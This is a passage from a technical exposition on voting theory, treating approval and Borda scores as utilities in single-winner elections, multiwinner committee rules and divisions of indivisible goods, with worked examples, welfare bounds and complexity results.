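With three items, the expected utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding them up over all voters gives:

expected welfare of x = (Borda score of x + n)/(m + 1)

In Profile 2, the expected welfare is 4.25 for A, 5.25 for B and 4 for C. The Borda winner always has the highest expected welfare, so under these assumptions no rule that uses only rankings does better on average, whatever the number of voters. This result quantifies Maskin's idea that the items a voter ranks between two others indicate how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

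### Other assumptions give other points

Boutilier and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule on rankings is a scoring rule if voters' utilities are independent of one another and come from the same distribution, and that distribution treats all items alike. The points for each position are the expected utility of the item in that position.

If a voter's utilities for three items are independent draws from any symmetric distribution, the expected utilities of the voter's first, second and third choices are equally spaced, like Borda points. With four items, this is no longer true for a normal distribution. The expected utilities are about 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03 standard deviations from the mean, so the top and bottom steps are larger than the middle one.

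Skewed distributions matter more. Under an exponential distribution, where most items are mediocre and a few are excellent, the step between positions r and r + 1 is proportional to 1/r, which gives points of 3, 1 and 0 for three items. With these points, A and B tie in Profile 1 at 9 each, so B's Borda victory depends on how utilities are distributed.

The best points also depend on what the group wants to maximize. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) replaces the sum of utilities with a family of averages that give more or less weight to the worst-off voters. One of these averages uses the product of the utilities, which is largest when they are both high and equal. In large electorates, the best points for this goal are the expected logarithms of the utilities. If the utilities are uniform and there are three items, these points are equivalent to 3, 2 and 0, and B wins Profile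 1 by 12 to 9. As the weight on the worst-off voter increases, the best rule approaches anti-plurality, provided that utilities are bounded and stay above some positive minimum. As the weight on the best-off voter increases, the best rule approaches plurality.

A group that doesn't know the distribution of voters' utilities could use binomial voting, the subject of *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023). If a voter's utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability that the item in a given position is above the distribution's median is the same whatever the distribution is. Binomial voting gives each position points proportional to that probability. The points are equivalent to Borda points with three items, and to 14, 10, 4 and 0 with four. An item's total is proportional to the approval score an observer would expect it to get if every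 voter approved the items above the median.

All these results assume that every ranking is equally likely, which Boutilier and colleagues consider unrealistic. They propose estimating the best points from samples of voters' utilities. Armstrong and Mattei also simulated elections in which voters and items had random positions in space, and a voter's utility for an item fell with the distance between them. The best points were sometimes quite unlike any standard scale, but when the space was a cube, the Borda count did almost as well as the best points they found.

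### The best cutoff for an approval ballot

Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, measures how well a rule serves welfare by its effectiveness:

effectiveness = (welfare of the elected item − welfare of a random item) ÷ (welfare of the best item − welfare of a random item)

Each term is an average over many elections. A rule that elects items at random scores 0, and one that always elects the best item scores 100 percent.

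In a large electorate where all items are alike in advance, effectiveness equals the correlation between the points voters give and their utilities, both measured relative to their average on each ballot. This is because the items' point totals and welfare approximately follow a joint normal distribution, so an item that leads on points also leads in welfare to the extent that the two are correlated.

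If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and everyone approves the items above a fixed standard t, the correlation between approvals and utilities is √(3t(1 − t)). The best cutoff is t = 1/2, where the correlation is 86.6 percent. Voters approve almost everything when the standard is very low and almost nothing when it is very high, so the ballots carry little information in either case.

Voters who want to influence the result but know nothing about the other ballots do best with the moving cutoff described earlier, the average of the items on offer. With three or more items, the effectiveness of approval voting is then

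(3m − 2) ÷ (2√((3m − 1)(m − 1)))

For three items this is 87.5 percent, the figure Weber found. endolith transcribes Weber's formulas for the other two rules in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*. They are √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality and √(m/(m + 1)) for the Borda count.

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, used computer simulations instead. The right half of the table shows the results for 25 voters whose utilities were random but rescaled so that each voter's ranged from 0 to 1:

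| Items | Plurality, Weber's model | Approval, Weber's model | Borda, Weber's model | Plurality, Merrill | Approval, Merrill | Borda, Merrill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 83.0% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 87.0% | 89.4% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 86.7% | 95.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% | 95.9% |

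Merrill's figures are higher mainly because rescaling removes differences in how much voters care. When there are only two items, rescaling gives every voter the same amount at stake, so the majority's choice always has the highest welfare.

Approval voting does slightly better than the Borda count with three items because the cutoff shows whether the middle item is closer to the top or the bottom. Rankings don't contain this information, so approval voting can do better even though the Borda count is the best rule on rankings. With many items, the order matters more. A voter's 20th choice out of 100 almost certainly has a utility near 0.8, whereas an approval only shows that the utility is above average. The Borda count's effectiveness therefore approaches 100 percent as items are added, while approval voting's approaches 86.6 percent.

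The differences are smaller when voters and candidates have positions on issues. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints Merrill's figures for five candidates and 1,000 voters under eight sets of spatial assumptions. The Borda count scores 96 to 99 percent and approval voting 95 to 98. Plurality ranges from 93 percent down to −1, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. It does worst when the candidates are closer together than the voters, because central candidates then split the votes of the people around them, which helps candidates further out.

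### When some voters care more than others

Both rules give every voter's ballot the same weight, even if one voter has much more at stake than another. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) shows that this need not matter much in a large electorate, because random differences average out. One theorem covers a planner who adds up voters' reported utilities, when each report contains errors and the planner doesn't know exactly how to compare utilities between voters. In an example with 600,000 voters, there is a 99 percent chance that the chosen option's average utility is within 1.1 percent of the utility range from the best possible average. Pivato derives similar results for the Borda count and approval voting under further assumptions about how voters' utilities shape their ballots.

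Differences in how much voters have at stake average out only if they are unrelated to what the voters want. In Profile 1, the expected welfare under uniform utilities is 3 for B and 2.75 for A. If the three voters who rank A first have twice as much at stake as the other two, the figures become 4.5 for B and 5 for A. The Borda count would still wrongly elect B, even if the five voters were copied a million times.

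### The worst case

A rule can do well on average and still fail badly in some elections. The distortion of a rule is the highest possible ratio of the best item's welfare to the elected item's, over all profiles and all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 means the rule always elects the best item.

Without limits on utilities, every deterministic rule based on rankings has unbounded distortion. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, the rule has to elect one of them, and the losing voter may care a million times more. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1.

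Under this assumption, the distortion of plurality is at most m². The winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, and a favourite is worth at least 1/m to each of them, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No item can have a welfare above n. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, note that no rule on rankings without chance can improve on the order of m², and that the Borda count has no bound at all. Two voters and four items are enough to show this:

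- 1 voter ranks A over B over C over D
- 1 voter ranks D over B over C over A

B wins the Borda count with 4 points, to 3 each for A and D and 2 for C. But each voter's utility may be almost 1 for their favourite and almost 0 for everything else. Electing B then produces almost no total welfare, while electing A or D would produce about 1.

For approval voting, the worst case depends on the cutoff. If preferences are dichotomous, with utilities of 0 and 1, and voters approve exactly the good items, the approval score equals the welfare and the distortion is 1. If each voter's utilities add up to 1 and everyone approves the items that are at least as good as their own average, 1/m, the distortion is at most 2m − 1. Let a be the number of the n voters who approve the winner. The winner's welfare is at least a/m. A rival has at most a approvals, worth at most 1 each, and gets less than 1/m from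 each of the other voters, so its welfare is at most a + (n − a)/m. The ratio of the rival's welfare to the winner's is therefore at most m + n/a − 1. Everyone approves at least one item, so a is at least n/m and the ratio cannot exceed 2m − 1. With ten items, the bound is 19, compared with 100 for plurality. The guarantee disappears if voters can choose any cutoff, because they may then approve items that are worth almost nothing to them.

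The Borda count fails in the four-item example because both voters put B second although they hardly care about anything below first place. Real voters might order such items more or less at random. Alipour and Goyal study this possibility with utilities between 0 and 1, a large electorate and noisy rankings. A voter ranks x above y with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where a higher β means less noise. Small differences in utility produce near coin tosses, while large ones produce consistent rankings, so the frequency of each comparison now carries information about intensity. In the example, with many voters of each type, A and D would finish ahead of B and C. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), regardless of the number of items. For β = 5, this is about 5.1. The distortion of plurality can still grow with the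 number of items, up to a limit that increases exponentially with β.

Developers use similar formulas to train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, a single utility function fitted to the pooled choices of people with different preferences ranks the items by Borda count. This function can therefore rank a majority's favourite below a compromise, as the Borda count does in Profile 1.

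### Votes as evidence about the best item

Sometimes voters want the same thing but disagree about which item will provide it, as when engineers choose the safest of three designs. Condorcet treated voting as a way to find the right answer from fallible judgements, and Young revived this approach in 1988. In Condorcet's model, which Young used, a voter comparing two items picks the better one with probability p, which is above one half and the same for every voter and pair, and all errors are independent.

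Suppose Profile 1 came from such voters, and that all six true orders of the items were equally likely beforehand. The five ballots contain 15 comparisons. If A is best, the true order is either A over B over C, which agrees with 11 of them, or A over C over B, which agrees with 6. If B is best, the two possible orders agree with 10 and 9. Each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood of an order by λ = p/(1 − p), so A is more likely than B to be best if

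λ¹¹ + λ⁶ > λ¹⁰ + λ⁹

This holds when p is above about 59.4 percent. Below that, B, the Borda winner, is more likely to be best, even though the single most likely order still ranks A first.

The same pattern holds in general: when p is close to one half, the probability that x is best is approximately a constant plus a multiple of its symmetric Borda score. This is because the comparisons between x and its rivals count in every order with x at the top, while those among the rivals cancel out. The item with the highest Borda score is therefore the best guess when individual judgements are only slightly better than chance. When voters are more accurate, treating each comparison as equally informative about the winner can be wrong.

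A different model makes the Borda winner the most likely best item however accurate the voters are. Suppose each voter is q times as likely to rank the best item in one position as in the next one down, with q above 1, and orders the other items at random. The likelihood of the ballots if x is best is then proportional to q raised to the power of x's Borda score. This model ignores any differences in quality among the other items.

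The corresponding model for approval voting has voters approve the best item with probability a and each other item with a lower probability b, all independently. A voter who approves x but not y then multiplies the odds that x is best, compared with y, by

a(1 − b) ÷ (b(1 − a))

Voters who approve both items or neither leave these odds unchanged, so the item with the most approvals is the most likely to be best. This assumes that a and b are the same for every voter. If a voter approves the best item 60 percent of the time and any other item 10 percent of the time, their approval of just one of the two items multiplies the odds in its favor by 13.5. For a voter whose figures are 90 and 80 percent, the factor is only 2.25, but approval voting gives both ballots the same weight.

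With enough voters, approval counts can also find the best items under weaker conditions. Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, study votes on public projects whose quality voters cannot observe directly. If all projects cost the same and voters approve those that impress them, the probability that approval voting finds the best affordable set approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The main condition is that a better project is always more likely to impress a voter than a worse one. This condition fails if, for example, a familiar but mediocre project impresses 60 percent of voters and an excellent but obscure one impresses 40 percent, and adding voters then makes the wrong result more likely. Han and colleagues also find that voters who care only about quality have an incentive to report their impressions honestly only under very restrictive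 conditions.

Independence between voters is just as important. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and that five voters approve only A while three approve only B. If all eight judged for themselves, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of A. If A's five supporters all copied the same review, their approvals amount to one judgement, and the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of B.

Adding voters doesn't solve this problem if many of them share a source. Suppose there are two items and each independent voter picks the better one with probability 0.6. In a large electorate, the better item leads by 20 percentage points among these voters. But if more than a sixth of the electorate follows a single review and the review is wrong, the worse item wins. If the review is only as accurate as a single voter, this happens 40 percent of the time, however many people vote. The result holds for both approval voting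 and the Borda count, since both reduce to a majority vote when each voter picks one of two items.

With three or more items, the Borda count can also count the same error twice on a single ballot. If B and C are nearly identical designs, an engineer who underrates A compared with B will probably underrate it compared with C too. Young's model treats these as two independent errors, and the Borda count takes a point from A for each.

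## Approval and Borda scores as utilities when several items are chosen

Some elections choose several items, such as ten films for an airline's planes or the journals a library can afford. The simplest way to choose k items with approval voting or the Borda count is to elect the k with the highest totals. This works well for a shortlist, but the airline could end up with ten films that suit the same passengers and nothing for the rest. To avoid that, a rule has to depend on what each voter gets from the set as a whole. Researchers therefore treat the points a voter gives an item as the voter's utility for having it in the chosen set, and combine these utilities into a value for the set.

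### From points to the value of a set

Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014), in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, set out a general way to do this. Each voter has a utility of at least zero for every item, and the rule has a list of weights w₁, w₂, …, wₖ. To find what a set is worth to a voter, sort the voter's utilities for the k chosen items from highest to lowest, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₖ, and multiply each by the weight for its position:

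value of the set to the voter = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

This sum is an ordered weighted average, although here the weights need not add up to 1. The rule adds these sums over all voters and elects the set with the highest total. Because each voter's utilities are sorted separately, the same item can have weight w₁ for one voter and w₂ for another. When k is 1, the rule is ordinary approval voting or the Borda count, depending on the utilities.

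The weights describe how people use the set. If each passenger watches only their favourite of the chosen films, the weights are 1, 0, …, 0. If a passenger is equally likely to watch any number of films from none to all k, starting with the best, the weights are proportional to k, k − 1, …, 1. If each journal in a library is available with probability p and a reader takes the best available one, the weights are p, p(1 − p), p(1 − p)² and so on.

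Weights can be negative. *Parameterized Algorithms for Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of professors choosing a batch of doctoral students. A professor gets utility 1 from each student who shares their interests, but has to find time for all of them. With weights 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, the professor is happiest with two or three such students and prefers having none to having six.

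The framework assumes that a voter's utility for one item doesn't depend on which other items the group chooses, so it cannot represent a voter who values a film only if its prequel is also on the plane.

### The rules that the framework covers

Three lists of weights and the two kinds of points give six rules, most of which people had proposed separately:

| Weights | Approval utilities (1 or 0) | Borda utilities (m − r) |
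|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, …, 1 | Multiwinner approval voting | k-Borda |
| 1, 0, …, 0 | Approval Chamberlin–Courant rule | Chamberlin–Courant rule |
| 1, 1/2, …, 1/k | Proportional approval voting | Harmonic Borda |

With equal weights, a voter's utility is the sum of their scores for the chosen items, so the rule elects the k items with the highest totals. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only each voter's score for their favourite chosen item, which represents that voter. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed it in 1983 with Borda points. According to *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017), the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele suggested the approval version in 1895, along with proportional approval voting, which Forest Simmons later reinvented and named. Under proportional approval voting, the first chosen item that a voter approves is worth 1, the next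 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on.

Suppose ten voters have to choose two of four items. Six voters approve A and B, and four approve C and D:

| Chosen set | Weights 1, 1 | Weights 1, 0 | Weights 1, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| One from each pair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C and D | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Multiwinner approval voting elects A and B, which leaves four voters with no elected item they approve. Proportional approval voting and the Chamberlin–Courant rule each elect one item from each pair. If the groups have seven and three voters instead, proportional approval voting also elects A and B, which score 10.5 against 10 for one item from each pair. The Chamberlin–Courant rule still elects one from each. The larger group wins both places under proportional approval voting when it has more than two thirds of the voters.

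Borda utilities can change this result even with equal weights. If the six voters rank A over B over C over D and the four rank C over D over A over B, the totals are 22 for A, 12 for B, 18 for C and 8 for D, so k-Borda elects A and C. But if each group still prefers the same pair and is evenly split on the order within each pair, A and B have 17 points each and C and D have 13 each, so the majority gets both A and B. C's election in the first case depends on the majority agreeing that A is better than B and that C is better than D.

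An example with six voters and six items from Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang separates the three rules that use Borda utilities. The voters choose three items:

- 3 voters rank A over B over C over E over F over D
- 2 voters rank F over A over D over C over E over B
- 1 voter ranks E over D over B over C over F over A

| Chosen set | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 0, 0 | Weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
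| A, B, C | 53 | 26 | 38 |
| A, B, F | 52 | 28 | 39.5 |
| A, E, F | 50 | 30 | 39.2 |

Each of these sets wins under one of the rules. k-Borda includes C, which no voter ranks above third. The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives every voter their favourite, including E for the single voter. Harmonic Borda leaves out E and gives the three voters who agree with one another their top two items.

### Excellence, diversity and proportionality

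Lackner and Skowron illustrate the different aims of the approval rules with an example in which 100 voters choose three items. Sixty-six approve A, B and C, 33 approve only D, and one approves only E. Multiwinner approval voting elects A, B and C, the items with the most support. Proportional approval voting elects D and two of A, B and C. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects D, E and one of A, B and C, so that every voter has an approved item, but the one voter who approves E then gets as many places as the 66 who approve A, B and C.

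A group choosing finalists for a prize has little reason to reject a strong candidate just because the judges who like that candidate also like another. A parliament should usually reflect the sizes of the groups that elect it. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is more suitable for choosing films for a plane, since a passenger who has one good film to watch gains little from a second.

Lackner and Skowron show that these three rules share most of their axioms. They study rules that rank all sets of size k. For such rules, consistency means that if two separate groups of voters both rank one set above another, the merged group must do so too. Any rule that satisfies consistency, anonymity, neutrality, continuity and a mild condition about items that nobody approves must add up a score from each voter, and that score can depend only on how many of the chosen items the voter approves and how many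 items they approve in total.

One more axiom then singles out each rule, and all three axioms concern simple profiles in which any two voters approve either the same items or none in common:

- Disjoint equality gives multiwinner approval voting. If no item has more than one approval, all sets of k approved items must tie.
- D'Hondt proportionality gives proportional approval voting. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide seats among parties, gives each seat in turn to the party with the highest ratio of votes to seats already won plus one.
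- Disjoint diversity gives the Chamberlin–Courant rule, apart from the trivial rule that ranks all sets equally. Some winning set must include an item from each of the k largest groups, or from every group if there are fewer than k.

The weights follow from these axioms. For disjoint equality, suppose one voter approves several items and each of the others approves a different single item. Replacing another voter's item with one more of the first voter's must leave the total unchanged, so every additional item is worth as much as the first. For D'Hondt proportionality, suppose x voters approve the same list and one voter approves a single item not on it. The D'Hondt ratio for the group's xth seat is x/x = 1, the same as for the single voter's first seat, so the xth item must be worth as much to the x voters together as a first item is to one voter, or 1/x to each of them.

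When groups of 9, 21, 28 and 42 voters each approve their own list of ten candidates for ten seats, proportional approval voting gives the groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 seats, respectively. Multiwinner approval voting would give all ten seats to the largest group.

Most applications need only the winning sets, not a full ranking. For rules that return only winning sets, Dong and Lederer's *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules* characterizes those that apply a list of non-negative weights to approval utilities. Besides anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity, it uses independence of losers, which requires that a winning set still win if some voters withdraw their approval from items outside it. Satisfaction approval voting violates this axiom because it divides one point equally among the items a voter approves. When a voter withdraws approval from one losing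 item, another losing item on the same ballot gains points and may overtake a winner.

The characterizations of single-winner rules on rankings also extend to choosing several items. In 1992 Bernard Debord characterized k-Borda by neutrality, faithfulness, consistency and cancellation, the same kinds of axioms Young had used for the Borda count. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) extends the theorem of Smith and Young to rules that award points based on the positions of all k chosen items in a voter's ranking. Both k-Borda and the Chamberlin–Courant rule belong to this family.

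Committee monotonicity, a further axiom, requires that increasing k never remove an item already chosen. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, show that k-Borda satisfies it and the Chamberlin–Courant rule does not. In one of their examples, one voter ranks B over C over D over A, and the other ranks A over C over D over B. With k = 1, both rules elect C, which has 4 points. With k = 2, k-Borda keeps C and adds A or B, while the Chamberlin–Courant rule drops C and elects A and B, giving both voters their favourite. Dropping C would be hard to justify for a shortlist, since the best candidate would lose their place because the list got longer. If the items are films, however, keeping C would mean that one passenger misses their favourite with no benefit to the other.

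### How hard it is to find the best set

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of 100. With equal weights, a computer can find the best set without comparing them all, by picking the ten items with the highest totals. Skowron and colleagues prove that if the weights never increase and are not all equal, finding the best set is NP-hard with approval utilities. Finding the best set under the Chamberlin–Courant rule is also NP-hard with Borda utilities.

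Changing a single weight can make the problem NP-hard. Suppose the weights are 1, …, 1, 0, so that every chosen item counts except the voter's least-liked one, and k is at least 3. Let the items be the points in any network of points and lines. For each line, add two voters, one who approves just the two endpoints and one who approves everything else. If the chosen set contains neither endpoint, the first voter gets 0 and the second gets k − 1. If it contains one or both, the two voters get k in total. The total score is therefore at most k times the number of lines, and a set reaches this exactly when it contains an endpoint of every line. Deciding whether such a set of k points exists is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

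Approximating the best total is easier than finding it exactly. A greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises the total most. When weights never increase, its total is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible. With approval utilities and weights 1, 0, …, 0, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless P = NP. The 2015 version of *Finding a Collective Set of Items* notes that the greedy method for proportional approval voting is an old voting rule. Thiele devised it, and Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s.

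Borda utilities allow much better guarantees for the Chamberlin–Courant rule than approval utilities do. An approval voter who likes only one item gets nothing if the group leaves it out, whereas a Borda voter with 100 items gets at least 90 of the possible 99 points from anything in their top ten. The 2015 paper uses this in an algorithm that marks, for example, the top 15 percent of each voter's ranking, then repeatedly chooses the item marked for the most voters who don't yet have a marked item in the set. On average, an item is marked for 15 percent of these voters, so the best one is marked for at least that many. After 20 choices, fewer than 4 percent of voters are left and everyone else has at least 85 percent of the maximum utility, so the set reaches at least 81 percent of the best total. With 100 choices and the top 5 percent marked, it reaches 94 percent. Combined with an exhaustive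 search when k is small, this method can come as close to the best total as desired.

When there are few voters and many items, approval utilities are easier to handle than Borda utilities. Items can be grouped into types by which voters approve them. With five voters, there are at most 32 types, so an algorithm only has to decide how many items of each type to take. Borda utilities don't allow this grouping, because a voter never gives two items the same points. Bredereck and colleagues find fast exact algorithms for many lists of weights when there are few approval voters, but only an approximation for Harmonic Borda. In 2020, it was still not known whether a fast exact algorithm exists for Harmonic Borda.

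| Weights and utilities | Many voters | Few voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, …, 1, either kind | Fast and exact | Fast and exact |
| 1, 0, …, 0, approval | NP-hard, 63% guaranteed | Fast and exact |
| 1, 0, …, 0, Borda | NP-hard, any share below 100% guaranteed | Fast and exact |
| 1, 1/2, …, 1/k, approval | NP-hard, at least 63% guaranteed | Fast and exact |
| 1, 1/2, …, 1/k, Borda | NP-hard, at least 63% guaranteed | Fast approximation |

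Bredereck and colleagues obtain their approximation by converting numerical utilities into approvals. Under Borda utilities, one voter is equivalent to m − 1 approval voters, who approve that voter's top item, top two items, and so on up to the top m − 1. This extends the earlier formula that builds a Borda score from k-approval scores, and it works for any weights. In the example with six items, a voter who ranks A first gets 5 + 4/2 + 1/3 = 7⅓ from A, B and F under Harmonic Borda. The five equivalent approval voters get 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1⅚, which also add up to 7⅓. But 100 voters with 50 items become 4,900 approval voters, too many for an exact algorithm that is fast only with few voters. The approximation therefore first rounds the utilities to a coarser scale, which keeps the number of approval voters small.

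### Why these two utilities became the standard cases

The framework accepts any utilities, but people find them hard to report. Few passengers could say how many units of utility they would get from each film on a list, but most could tick the films they like or rank a short list. Skowron and colleagues took approval and Borda utilities from the familiar single-winner rules, which need only these ballots.

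Approval and Borda scores also put every voter on the same scale, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more than others. As with a single winner, it doesn't matter where the scale starts, because all the sets have k items. The main assumption behind Borda utilities is that they are equally spaced, which is correct on average when utilities are independent and uniform. This justification extends to every list of weights, because a voter's ranking determines the order in which the utilities are sorted.

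Approval and Borda utilities together cover most of the rules that people had already proposed, so a theorem about a list of weights applies directly to a known rule. In a shorter version of *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, Skowron and colleagues describe the two as extreme ends of a spectrum, with voters who simply like or dislike items at one end and voters with evenly graded opinions at the other. Studying both is useful because, as the complexity results show, an algorithm that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

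These are good reasons for using the two utilities in theory, but they don't show that real voters' utilities look like either. With equal weights, someone who approves five of the chosen films counts as five times as satisfied as someone who approves one, even if the first person finds all five only tolerable and the second loves that one film.

### Recent alternatives

*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) uses two measures to decide whether a voter gains from a dishonest ballot. One compares the voter's favourite item in each winning set, and the other compares the sets' total Borda points. The measures can disagree. For a voter who ranks six items in the order A to F, the set of A and F is better by the first measure because it contains A, but the set of B and D is better by the second because it has 6 points rather than 5. In every successful manipulation the paper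 examines, the voter gains by both measures, so the paper's conclusions don't depend on which one is used.

Other researchers start from arbitrary additive utilities and treat approvals as a special case, as in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026). This makes theorems more general but doesn't give a group a way to learn the utilities.

In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) ask how much more a ballot needs to reveal. They assume each voter's utilities add up to 1. The organizers announce t thresholds, which divide utility into t + 1 levels, and voters sort the items into these levels. With one threshold, this is an approval ballot with a fixed utility cutoff for approval.

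Their rule replaces each utility with the lower end of its level and elects the set with the highest resulting welfare. The best possible welfare is at most 2(2m)^(1/t) times the welfare of the elected set. For 100 items, this bound is 400 with one threshold, about 28 with two and about 12 with three. A rule that sometimes elects a random set reduces the bound for one threshold to 20 or less. These bounds describe the worst case, so typical losses may be far smaller. They hold for any k and for many ways of valuing a set, including all three lists of weights in the table of named rules. For a fixed k, no rule can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor as m grows.

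When items have different costs, even an approval ballot doesn't determine the utilities. Suppose a city can build one park for 60,000 euros or three playgrounds for 20,000 each, and a resident approves all four projects. The resident prefers the playgrounds by 3 to 1 if each approved project is worth 1, but is indifferent if each is worth its cost. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, replaces both assumptions with general additive utilities and asks when a group of voters has been unfairly neglected.

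EJR+ is an existing axiom for approval ballots and items of equal cost. When n voters choose k items, it requires that if at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same unchosen item, at least one of them approves at least ℓ of the chosen items. For example, if ten voters choose five items and four of them approve the same unchosen item, at least one of those four must approve at least two of the chosen items.

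Skowron restates this in terms of payments. With a budget b, each voter's fair share is b/n. Take any group S and any project c that was left out, and divide the project's cost by the group's total utility for it. This gives a price per unit of utility. If every member could have paid for c and all the chosen projects at this price without exceeding b/n, the group has a legitimate complaint. A fair outcome therefore needs at least one member i of every such group for whom

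price × (i's utility for c + i's utility for the chosen set) > b/n

With approval utilities and equal costs, this condition is the same as EJR+.

The Method of Equal Shares turns the same idea into a voting rule. It gives each voter b/n to spend, and supporters of a project share its cost in proportion to their utilities until their money runs out. The method always buys the project that its supporters can afford at the lowest price per unit of utility. Voters can therefore report how strongly they feel, since someone who reports very large utilities still has only b/n to spend.

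## Approval and Borda scores as utilities when items are divided

Approval and Borda scores can also serve as utilities when items are divided among people, as when heirs divide the contents of a house. Unlike a park or a playground, which serves everyone in a city, each item benefits only the person who receives it. The utility of a person's bundle, the set of items they receive, is the sum of the points their ballot gives to those items.

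Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues (2017), in *Positional Scoring-Based Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, study rules of this kind for rankings. These rules take their points from a scoring rule and pick the allocation with the highest total utility or the one that is best for the worst-off person. A third possibility is the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities. It rewards balance, since 5 × 5 is more than 7 × 3. (If someone has to end up with zero, the rule first maximizes the number of people with positive utility and then multiplies only their utilities.)

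An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. If two people want the only item, one of them will envy the other, so researchers often settle for envy-freeness up to one item. This allows Ann to envy Ben if removing some single item from Ben's bundle would end her envy. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

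The highest total is easy to find because each item can go to whoever gives it the most points, but the result can be lopsided. Suppose Ann ranks w over x over y over z, and Ben ranks z over w over x over y. Ben gives more points than Ann only to z, so Ann gets the other three items.

### Where the scale starts now matters

Adding the same number to every item's points doesn't change who wins an election, but it favours larger bundles when people divide items. If the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0, w is worth 3 to Ann, the same as x and y together. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, w is worth 4 to her and the pair is worth 5.

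The constant can also change which allocation a rule chooses. For Ann and Ben, the highest Nash product always comes from one of these two allocations:

| Points | Ann gets w, x, y and Ben gets z | Product | Ann gets w, y and Ben gets x, z | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 and 4 | 36 | 6 and 6 | 36 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 12 and 5 | 60 | 8 and 8 | 64 |

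Whether Ben envies Ann also depends on the scale. In the first allocation, he values Ann's three items at 3 points on the top scale, the same as his own item, so he does not envy her. On the middle scale he values her items at 6 points and his own at 4, so he does. Only the comparison of allocations by total score is unaffected, because every allocation hands out the same number of items and a change of scale therefore adds the same amount to each total.

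Baumeister and colleagues give the last item 1 point, so that getting it is better than getting nothing. This is a good reason to start above zero, but not to start at 1 rather than 2 or 10. If the scale starts at a very large number, differences in rank hardly matter, and a rule that favours the worst-off person gives everyone as close to the same number of items as possible. Choosing where to start the scale therefore means deciding how much the number of items should count compared with their ranks, which can't be determined from the rankings.

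### Equal scores can hide unequal bundles

Suppose that Ann and Ben both rank w over x over y over z, and that Ann gets w and z while Ben gets x and y. With points 4, 3, 2 and 1, each bundle is worth 5, so the division looks equal. But if both people's true values are 10, 3, 2 and 1, Ann's bundle is worth 11 and Ben's is worth 5. If the true values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, Ann's is worth 11 and Ben's is worth 17.

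The assumption of equal steps is riskier here than in a large election, where errors about individual voters can average out. Ben gets only his own bundle, so if its value to him is overestimated, underestimating the value of someone else's bundle doesn't compensate him. Baumeister and colleagues do not claim that the points come close to people's actual utilities. They accept the approximation so that people only have to give rankings, and mention that the rules can also be seen as optimizing how fair a division looks to an outsider.

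### Taking turns

In *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, Bouveret and Lang look for the best picking sequence for an organizer to announce without knowing anything about people's preferences. People follow the sequence, taking turns to choose one of the remaining items. From a computer search of small cases, Bouveret and Lang conjectured that strict alternation gives two people the highest expected total of Borda points.

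Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*, proved this for any number of items. They assume that all rankings are equally likely, that the two rankings are independent and that both people always pick their favourite remaining item. With m items left, the person who picks gets m points and then faces the rest of the sequence with m − 1 items. To the other person, a random item has disappeared. An item worth q points among the remaining m − 1 was worth q + 1 in the longer list if the missing item ranked below it, which has probability q/m. On average it was therefore worth

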